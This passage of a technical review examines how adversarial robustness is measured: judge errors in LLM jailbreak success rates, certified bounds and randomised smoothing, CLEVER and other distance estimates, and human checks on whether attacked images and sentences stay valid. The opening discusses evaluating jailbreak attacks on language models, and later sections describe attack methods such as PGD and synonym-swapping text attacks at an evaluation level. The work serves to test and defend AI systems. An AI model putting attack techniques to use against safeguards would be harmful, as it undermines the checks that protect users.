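Suppose two language models each give a harmful answer to 10% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of those answers. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers and 15% of the second's, the measured rates of harmful answers are 13.5% and 22.5%. The second model looks much less safe even though the true rates are equal, and testing more requests would make this false difference look more certain.

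Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the tester counts a success whenever it flags any of 50 answers, the measured attack success rate would be 39% for a model that never gives a harmful answer, assuming independent errors. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish between tests where the same judge picks the best answer and scores it, and tests where a separate program picks the answer before the judge sees it.

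*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge jailbreaks. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT each use one fixed judge, which makes their results easier to compare. A fixed judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another, as in the example with 13.5% and 22.5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues' diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't measure how much evidence is missing or when more data would supply it. The objection is fair. Their two conditions can rule out a comparison between one attempt and ten, but a reader can't use them to decide how large a difference between two imperfectly matched tests must be to be believable.

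## Proofs and estimates that need no attack

Every score described so far depends on how well someone searched for errors. Testers can avoid the search by proving that no allowed change causes an error, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. They can also estimate how far each input lies from the nearest error, or measure how often random changes cause errors, but neither method gives a lower bound.

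### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that someone has proved the classifier gets right under every allowed change. The simplest proofs use interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take.

Suppose an image of a cat has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and a network has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

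The network outputs "cat" if $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$. Here $h_1$ is 1.0 and $h_2$ is 0.2, so the margin is 0.8. The next table shows how the intervals propagate through the network for two ℓ∞ budgets.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Second pixel | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Lowest margin by interval bounds | 0.4 | −0.4 |
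| True lowest margin | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1 the lower bound on the margin stays positive, which proves that no allowed change can fool the network. At ε = 0.3 the proof fails, although no adversarial example exists, because the bound combines two values that can't occur together. The lowest $h_1$ needs a first pixel of 0.3, while the highest $h_2$ needs the same pixel to be 0.9. In a deep network, the bound gets looser in this way from layer to layer.

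Exact methods avoid the slack but are slow. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) says that checking one input on a network with a few hundred neurons could take a few hours.

### Combining a proof with an attack

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean inputs right. A proof certifies 450 of them as robust, and an attack makes the classifier get 300 others wrong. Certified accuracy is 45% and accuracy under attack is 60%, so true robust accuracy lies between the two. The 15-point gap comes from the remaining 150 inputs, whose robustness is unknown because neither the proof nor the attack succeeded on them.

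Scores calculated from robust accuracy also become ranges. The absolute drop is between 30 and 45 points, and the relative drop is between 33% and 50%. A second classifier with 40% certified accuracy and 55% accuracy under attack might have higher or lower robust accuracy than the first. The order would be certain only if one classifier's certified accuracy exceeded the other's accuracy under attack.

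Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is vulnerable, and high accuracy under attack is weak evidence that it is robust. The range between these two accuracies is valid only if the proof and the attack are for the same classifier, norm and budget.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for large networks by changing the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019:

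$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_+) - \Phi^{-1}(p_-)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_+$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and $p_-$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. No change to the input with an ℓ2 norm smaller than $r$ can alter the smoothed classifier's predicted label.

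Suppose σ is 0.5, the winning label has a probability of at least 90%, and no other label exceeds 10%. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to these two bounds gives 1.28 and −1.28, so $r$ is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the label is also correct, the input counts towards certified accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The network inside it may have no robust accuracy at all, so the tester has to attack the whole voting procedure to find the upper end of the range.

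The tester also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that that label's probability is at least 99.3%. At σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises to about 1.91. At this confidence, up to about one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong.

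### Why ℓ∞ certificates are harder to get

A change to an image with $d$ colour values can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as large in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, so covering an ℓ∞ budget with the formula above requires an ℓ2 radius $\sqrt{d}$ times the budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74.

The table shows what share of the votes the correct label needs for smoothing to certify a CIFAR-10 image, if all the remaining votes go to one other label.

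| Noise σ | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | all but about two in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 99.975% |
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 95.9% |

Nobody could run enough noisy copies of an image to establish the value at the top right. Adding more noise reduces the number needed but makes the image harder to recognize. Szegedy and colleagues' handwritten digits were already barely readable at σ = 1. A smoothing certificate is therefore much harder to obtain for the RobustBench leader's 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 than for an attacked accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget.

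Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions, and they try to reduce $d$ instead. The first step of their method uses a noisy image to produce a mask that keeps the parts relevant to the task. The second step classifies the masked image, which needs less noise because an ℓ∞ attacker can change less of it. If the mask keeps only a tenth of the pixels, the variance of the second step's noise falls to a tenth.

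Lyu and colleagues report that this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points over ordinary smoothing. It raised standard accuracy by 1 to 15 points on benchmarks built from CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces.

A certificate is also valid only if the proof covers everything the classifier does. Some earlier methods chose a different noise level for each test image. Lyu and colleagues point out that the analysis behind several of these methods ignored how an attack might change that choice, so the certified radii were not sound guarantees.

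### CLEVER, an estimate of distance

Many networks have no useful certificate, so researchers have tried to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER. It starts from a sound theorem. If the correct class leads another class by 2 in raw score, and that lead can't shrink faster than 10 per unit of change, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.2 to close it. For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$,

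$$\text{distance} \ge \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

where $f_j$ is the raw score of class $j$ and $L_j$ is the steepest slope of the lead over that class in the region around $x$. For ℓ2 the slope is the length of the gradient. For ℓ∞ it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

Finding the steepest slope exactly is as hard as the original problem, so CLEVER estimates it as follows:

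1. Pick random points within a set radius of the input, and divide them into batches.
2. Compute the slope at each point and keep the largest one in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these largest slopes.
4. Use that upper end as the steepest slope, and divide the lead by it.
5. Repeat for the other classes and take the smallest result, up to the radius searched.

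The third step matters because the steepest point in a sample is usually less steep than the steepest point in the region. This step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the region's maximum steepness. If the estimate is still too low, CLEVER overstates the distance.

In Weng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet networks, CLEVER agreed with the distances found by strong attacks. They also counted the higher scores of networks with defensive distillation as a success. That evidence is questionable, since Carlini and Wagner had broken this defence in 2016. Distillation may have increased the true distances slightly, but the higher scores could equally be errors in the estimate.

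### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example when a model has masked gradients, and he showed that CLEVER can too.

One of his examples was a staircase function, like the earlier defence that rounds a pixel down to a multiple of 0.02. At a brightness of 0.51, the nearest error is 0.05 away. But almost every random point lies on a flat step, where the slope is zero. With a slope of zero, the lead can't shrink in CLEVER's calculation, so CLEVER would return the largest distance it is allowed to.

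Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the tester knows the network and can correct for this. CLEVER uses raw scores, so saturated probabilities don't hide the gradient, and its random points may fall outside a small masked region. For steps such as rounding, the paper uses BPDA, which leaves the step out when computing the gradient.

They tested the correction on 100 ImageNet photographs with a DenseNet-121, adding either JPEG compression or a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour. These are average ℓ2 distances to the second most likely class:

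| Input transformation | CLEVER |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Fewer bits per colour | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

An attack on the same images had to change them by an average of 0.206. The transformations did not inflate the scores, and Weng and colleagues concluded that the objection no longer applied.

The reply answers the example but not the general objection. BPDA helps only when the tester has already identified the step that masks the gradient, as the designer of an adaptive attack must also do. Even then, the result isn't guaranteed to be correct. In the one-pixel example, BPDA restores the slope of 20 and gives a distance of 0.05 for brightnesses of both 0.51 and 0.519, because both round to 0.50. That distance is correct for 0.51, but the true distance for 0.519 is 0.041.

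### Bounding the distance from both sides

If CLEVER gave a true lower bound, it could never exceed the size of a successful attack on the same image. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, checked this on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They ran PGD in very small steps, stopping as soon as the label changed, and then ran a second attack chosen for the norm. They compared the smaller of the two distances with CLEVER.

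One network had standard training, another had training on random distortions and noise, and the third had adversarial training. The last column gives the share of images for which the supposed lower bound was larger than the change that fooled the network.

| Training | Norm | Mean distance by attack | Mean CLEVER | Impossible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
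| Random distortions | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial | ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random distortions | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

In the last row, even the average lower bound is larger than the average upper bound. The real error rates could be higher still, because the attacks may have missed smaller changes that would expose more false bounds.

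Siedel and colleagues suggest that training on random noise may have caused errors in CLEVER's estimates, because CLEVER also samples at random. A network can be smooth at nearly all random points and still have steep slopes between them. On the standard network under ℓ2, increasing the sampling from 5 samples and 5 batches to 1,024 samples and 500 batches reduced the impossible results from 37% to 15%, but increased the running time from 15 minutes to over 18 hours.

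The upper bounds have a smaller flaw. The attacks failed on 4% of images for the adversarially trained network, and Siedel and colleagues assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image. The true distances may be larger, so the mean of 1.778 is not strictly an upper bound.

The distances still distinguish networks that have nearly the same accuracy at a single attack budget. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the standard network's accuracy was 0% and that of the network trained on random distortions was 1.4%, but the second network's mean distance was twice the first's.

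### GREAT Score

CLEVER needs gradients from many points around each image. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a much cheaper estimate that needs only the classifier's confidence. A generative model produces images of known classes, and the classifier labels each one. If $p_c$ is the confidence in the correct class and $p_j$ the highest confidence in any other, the image scores

$$g = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\cdot \max(p_c - p_j,\, 0)$$

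If a classifier assigns 90% confidence to the correct class and 6% to the next, $g$ is 1.25 × (0.90 − 0.06) = 1.05. If its answer is wrong, $g$ is zero. The GREAT Score is the average of $g$ over all the images, and Li and colleagues describe it as a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 distance to an error.

The GREAT Score can't be a lower bound on the average distance to a successful attack for classifiers in general. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so these distances stay the same. But the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, then gives nearly 100% confidence to every answer, and the GREAT Score approaches 1.25 times the network's accuracy. For a network like Siedel and colleagues' standard one, the supposed lower bound would be above 1, even though attacks succeed at an average distance of 0.146.

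The proof in GREAT Score seems to go wrong at one step. That step uses a theorem that limits how quickly a function can change once it has been averaged over Gaussian noise added to its input. In GREAT Score, the noise goes into the image generator, but the attacker changes the finished image, so the theorem doesn't limit the effect of the attack.

The score could still be useful for ranking models. Li and colleagues tested it on 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using 500 generated images, and measured how well the rankings matched using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

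| How the scores become confidences | Rank correlation with RobustBench |
|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature | −0.50 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.90 |

The temperature is a constant that divides the scores. Li and colleagues chose it to make the ranking match the distances found by an attack on the same models. The best result therefore depends on an attack, although computing the score itself doesn't require one. Without this tuning, their standard version had a correlation of 0.66.

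On ImageNet the correlation was 0.8, but with only five models. A random order would do at least that well one time in 15.

GREAT Score ran about 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, and it works on services that return only probabilities. Li and colleagues used it on six online services that classify the gender of faces, and all six scored lower on faces with eyeglasses. They also attacked one of the services, and its accuracy was 65.8% on faces with eyeglasses and 89.0% on faces without. Comparing groups of faces within one service is safer than comparing services, since each service may compute its probabilities differently.

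### RDI and the limits of agreement with attacks

The Robustness Difference Index, from Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, uses ordinary test inputs and measures how neatly a network separates them. It takes the feature vector that the network computes for each input near its output, and groups these vectors by predicted label. IntraD is the average distance from a vector to the centre of its group, and InterD is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. Then

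$$\text{RDI} = \frac{\text{InterD} - \text{IntraD}}{\max(\text{InterD}, \text{IntraD})}$$

If InterD is 6 and IntraD is 4, RDI is 0.33. Tighter groups, with an IntraD of 3, would raise it to 0.5. Unlike GREAT Score, RDI doesn't change if someone multiplies all the features by a constant. But it measures distances between features, while a perturbation budget limits changes to pixels. A small change in the pixels can move the features much further in one network than in another, even if the two networks' groups are equally well separated.

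Song and colleagues compared RDI with average accuracy under attack on five image datasets and one speech dataset. The two measures ranked the models in the same order on all six, and RDI took about a thirtieth as long as PGD.

However, the attacks behind this result were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by only 0.025 from its starting value, within a budget of 0.1. It left undefended networks with accuracies of 9% to 27%. Their true robust accuracy at such a large budget is probably close to zero, in which case the ranking would partly reflect how well each network resists a short search.

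Song and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised RDI for almost every network. This is better evidence for RDI because adversarial training has held up in retests, but it doesn't show that RDI can rank two defended networks.

Agreement with an attack-based ranking can show that a score that takes little compute is a good substitute for the attacks on similar models, but not that the score is right where the attacks are wrong. If an attack misses adversarial examples because of masked gradients, a score that matches its results has the same error, and a correct score would look wrong because it doesn't match.

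A more informative test would use models whose accuracy fell sharply in a retest, such as Zhang and Xu's network. If a score ranked that network correctly without tuning on the stronger attack, it would have detected something the original test missed. Without such evidence, GREAT Score and RDI are best suited to quick screening before an attack.

### How often random changes cause errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier stays correct when a random change alters the input:

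$$\text{PR}(x, \gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x + \delta) = y\right]$$

where the random change δ stays within a distance γ of the input. The tester must also say how likely each change is. The average over test inputs can never be lower than robust accuracy at the same budget, because an input that survives every change survives the random ones too.

A classifier's accuracy under random changes can be far higher than its robust accuracy. Suppose that for each of 1,000 images, 0.1% of the allowed changes cause an error. The classifier then classifies 99.9% of randomly changed images correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero because every image has an adversarial example.

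A simple classifier shows how an attacker can find such rare errors. Suppose it adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each weighted by +1 or −1. If each value moves up or down by 8 levels at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443. If an error requires a shift of 1,370, only about 0.1% of random changes cause one.

An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the changes don't cancel out. Changing 1,370 of the input values, fewer than half, by one level each is then enough to make the classifier fail. The same classifier withstands 99.9% of random changes of 8 levels.

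Randomised smoothing has the same trade-off. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28. If the classifier gives 99.9% of the noisy copies the same label, the certificate covers changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5.

Average-case error is the right measure when nobody is choosing the changes, as with sensor noise or transmission errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. At an error rate of 0.1%, a camera that classifies 30 frames a second would make about 108 errors an hour, which may be tolerable in a shop but unacceptable in a car. The measured rate is useful only if the random changes in the test resemble those that will occur in use.

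Testers can also measure an average far more reliably than a worst case. If 10,000 independent random changes cause no errors, testers can be 95% confident that such changes cause errors less than about 0.03% of the time. A failed attack gives no comparable bound on robust accuracy.

PRBench compares training methods across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and it also improved robustness to attacks. The specialised methods kept higher clean accuracy but protected less against attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for the worst case usually helps with random changes, but that the reverse does not hold.

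The frequency of errors can also distinguish models with the same robust accuracy. *How many perturbations break this model?*, by Olivier and Raj, introduces adversarial sparsity, which Li and colleagues summarise as a measure of how hard it is to find a successful perturbation. Suppose two classifiers have zero robust accuracy, so an attacker with the gradients could probably fool both. If 0.1% of random changes to an image fool the first and 30% fool the second, an attacker who can only try ten random changes has a 1% chance of fooling the first and a 97% chance of fooling the second.

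## Whether the test inputs are valid and resemble real attacks

Whether researchers use attacks, proofs or random sampling, they assume that an allowed change to an input doesn't change its correct label. If a change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. Researchers can check this assumption by having people label the altered inputs. Even if the original labels are still correct, the inputs may look nothing like what a real attacker would send.

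### Photographs that people relabel

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran this check on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best network was 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions.

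An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule is lenient, since one confident labeller is enough even when the other three disagree. Even so, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made the image look like that class. The rest showed no clear object.

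On average, people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. Their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% if they also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, but nobody checked those images.

Some of the missing 9.5 points are not due to the attack, because people also mislabel clean CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If the 25% means percentage points, people labeled about 89% of the clean versions correctly and about 300 incorrectly, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points.

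### A ceiling below 100%

Invalid images limit the score that even a perfect classifier can reach. Suppose that for 7% of test images, some allowed change produces a picture that people would put in another class. A classifier that always agrees with people must change its answer on those pictures. Each changed answer counts as an error, so the classifier can't score above 93%.

The 727 invalid images suggest a ceiling of about 92.7% for CIFAR-10. The true ceiling could be lower, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool a network and may have missed others that would fool people. Or it could be higher, because some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack. Invalid images explain only about 7 of the 26 points between the network's score and 100%.

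Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. The formulas level off near 90%, close to the 90.46% that people scored. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formulas describe networks under attacks aimed at those networks, while the people saw images that weren't designed to fool people.

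They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273 images). Removing only images that a network got wrong cannot lower its score, so a fair comparison would need one list of excluded images for all networks. Such a list is hard to make because the attack creates different images for each network. Earlier work they cite found that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

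### When the allowed regions overlap

If the budget is large enough, no classifier can be robust on two test images from different classes. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 0.6 apart under ℓ∞, and the budget is 0.4. The image halfway between them is 0.3 from each, so an attacker may alter either photograph to produce it. The classifier has to call it a cat to be robust on the first photograph and a dog to be robust on the second, so robust accuracy on this pair can't exceed 50%. At a budget of 0.6, the attacker can submit the dog photograph itself as an altered cat.

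One remedy is to allow a change only if the result stays closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, so that the allowed regions around different images don't overlap. Under this rule, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is as robust on the training data as any classifier can be.

The remedy still relies on the pixel distance between images, which may not match what people see. An altered image of a 3 can be closer to the original than to any other image in the dataset and still look like a 5.

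### Ignoring a change that matters

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance error. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that still labels it 3 is wrong, but its answer counts as a success in the standard test.

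To find such changes, they took MNIST digits and searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used that image to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

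| Budget | How the change was made | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | Automatically | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST. If 21% of digits can become another digit within that budget, a classifier that agrees with people can't score above 79%. Their network scored 89.3% under the strongest PGD test. If both figures are accurate, the network keeps the original label on at least 10% of digits when people would change it. The 21% comes from only 100 digits, so the 79% limit is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

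A correct proof of robustness does not prevent this problem, because it guarantees the original label even where a change to the input has made that label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On their 100 automatic changes, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the changes made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

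When automatic changes at a budget of 0.4 led people to give a digit a new label, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended model with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages rest on a few dozen digits, but every defended network in the comparison did worse than the undefended one under all three budgets.

A smaller budget reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even networks trained at ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 made more invariance errors than the undefended network. The experiments used only MNIST because at the time it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes.

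A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Copying the label of the nearest labelled image would then classify every new image correctly.

### Altered sentences

Readers can see any change to a sentence, so validity depends on whether the sentence keeps its meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE benchmark from five language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They attacked sentences by adding typos, swapping in synonyms or rearranging the grammar. Five paid annotators labelled each example that passed two automatic filters. An example stayed in the benchmark only if at least four annotators chose the original label.

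According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the examples are invalid or ambiguous. That figure is too high because it counts every example that the automatic filters removed. One filter removed examples that did not also fool two other models, which does not test whether the examples were valid. The other filter removed examples with more than 15% of their words changed. The table shows each stage separately for the attacks that alter individual words.

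| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by people | Share of the examples people saw that they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 53% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 71% |
| The same question, smaller dataset (RTE) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 58% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 70% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 68% |

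Annotators therefore rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw. They would have rejected some unaltered examples too, because they labeled ordinary examples correctly only 89.2% of the time for sentiment and 80.4% for MNLI. If their mistakes were independent, the four-out-of-five rule would reject about 9% of unaltered sentiment examples and 25% of unaltered MNLI examples. Most of the rejections still seem to be due to the attacks.

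Typos preserved the label much better than synonyms did. On the sentiment task, people rejected 22% of the examples from TextBugger, which adds typos, and 65% of those from SememePSO, which replaces words using a dictionary of meanings.

Human checks make AdvGLUE's labels more trustworthy, but its scores still aren't comparable with accuracy under attack on ordinary inputs. The average score of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, fell from 93.16 on the original tasks to 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The examples that passed the filters had already fooled three other models, so they are harder than a random sample of attacked sentences. AdvGLUE also contains examples people wrote from scratch, which have no clean version to compare with.

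### Stricter rules for text attacks

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how much an attack's result depends on the rules for a valid change. They studied two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each change preserved the meaning.

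The average ratings were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the paper's minimum of 4 ("agree"). The paper doesn't report what share of the examples was invalid. One example changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive, which is arguably the right response.

The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ, so they asked about meaning directly.

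They then tightened TextFooler's rules. Each replacement had to be much closer in meaning to the word it replaced, the whole sentence had to stay similar to the original, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. They set the similarity limits using further human ratings, and the average rating for meaning rose to about 4. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on BERT, a language model trained separately for each dataset.

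| Dataset | Success with the original rules | Success with the stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

These success rates count only inputs that the model classified correctly, so a tester could report a relative drop of 93% or 5% for the same Yelp classifier, depending on which attack they used. Of the stricter attack's rules, the one about individual words mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check changed the rate by less than 2 points.

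The lower figures may make BERT look more robust than it is, because strict rules also exclude some harmless rewordings. An attacker who can rephrase a whole sentence also has many options that this attack doesn't include.

Lenient rules can also make an attack look better than its rivals. TextFooler's designers had reported a higher success rate for it than for GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR under the same rules, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often, with rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the original rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the stricter ones. GeneticAttack's method also needed over 40 times as many queries.

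In a separate test, people could tell TextFooler's sentences from unaltered ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The difference matters only if a person also reads the text that the classifier receives.

### What real attackers do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of a situation where those rules would apply, with an existing system and an attacker who has a plausible motive.

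Many attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Morris and colleagues describe someone who distributes an illegal copy of a document and alters it to get past a filter. The readers know about the changes and don't mind them as long as the meaning stays the same. A test that limits the size of the changes would leave out most of what this attacker can do.

Real attackers may also search differently from testers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues titled a 2022 position paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

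*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons why gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the detector's gradients, and its operators don't give them a way to query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another. Suppose a record lists 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. If an attack raises only the average, to 520, the record describes traffic that nobody could send. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector.

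The lack of known gradient attacks is only moderate evidence that attackers don't use them. An altered file doesn't show how the attacker found the change, so a defender could receive one made with gradients and not recognise it. Attackers can also find errors without gradients, which mainly make the search more efficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection to gradient attacks by assuming an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

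### A minimum requirement or a forecast

Supporters of testing with small input changes can reply that these tests set a minimum requirement and were never meant to predict attacks. If an attacker can fool a classifier with changes that nobody notices, they can do at least as well when larger changes are also allowed.

A drop in performance under attack shows a real weakness only if real attackers can make the changes used in the test. Someone who uploads a photograph can set every pixel, so a classifier that fails the usual image test has a real weakness. The features of network traffic can't all be set independently, so a detector may fail the test only on records that could never occur. Passing the test is also weak evidence of safety against attackers who use other methods, such as rephrasing a sentence.

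A forecast needs information that robustness tests don't collect. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, and the classifier's accuracy on those inputs is $A_{\text{real}}$, then

$$\text{accuracy in use} = (1 - q)\,A + q\,A_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 94% and attackers send 1% of the inputs. If accuracy on the attackers' inputs is 74%, overall accuracy is 93.8%, and if it is 40%, overall accuracy is still 93.5%. Overall accuracy barely reflects performance on the attacks, although they may do nearly all the harm. A tester would need to estimate both the attackers' share of inputs, $q$, and the accuracy on those inputs, $A_{\text{real}}$, from the inputs that a deployed system receives.

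### Detectors and false alarms

Detectors of spam, malware or machine-written text usually give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the targets but also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

The threshold can change the reported drop more than the attack does. Suppose a detector of machine-written text produces scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for machine texts, with centres three standard deviations apart. An attack rewrites the machine texts and moves their curve one standard deviation towards the human one. The table shows the results for 1,000 machine texts.

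| False-positive rate | Caught before the attack | Caught after the attack | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 957 | 764 | 19.3 points | 20% |
| 5% | 912 | 639 | 27.3 points | 30% |
| 1% | 750 | 372 | 37.8 points | 50% |
| 0.1% | 464 | 138 | 32.6 points | 70% |

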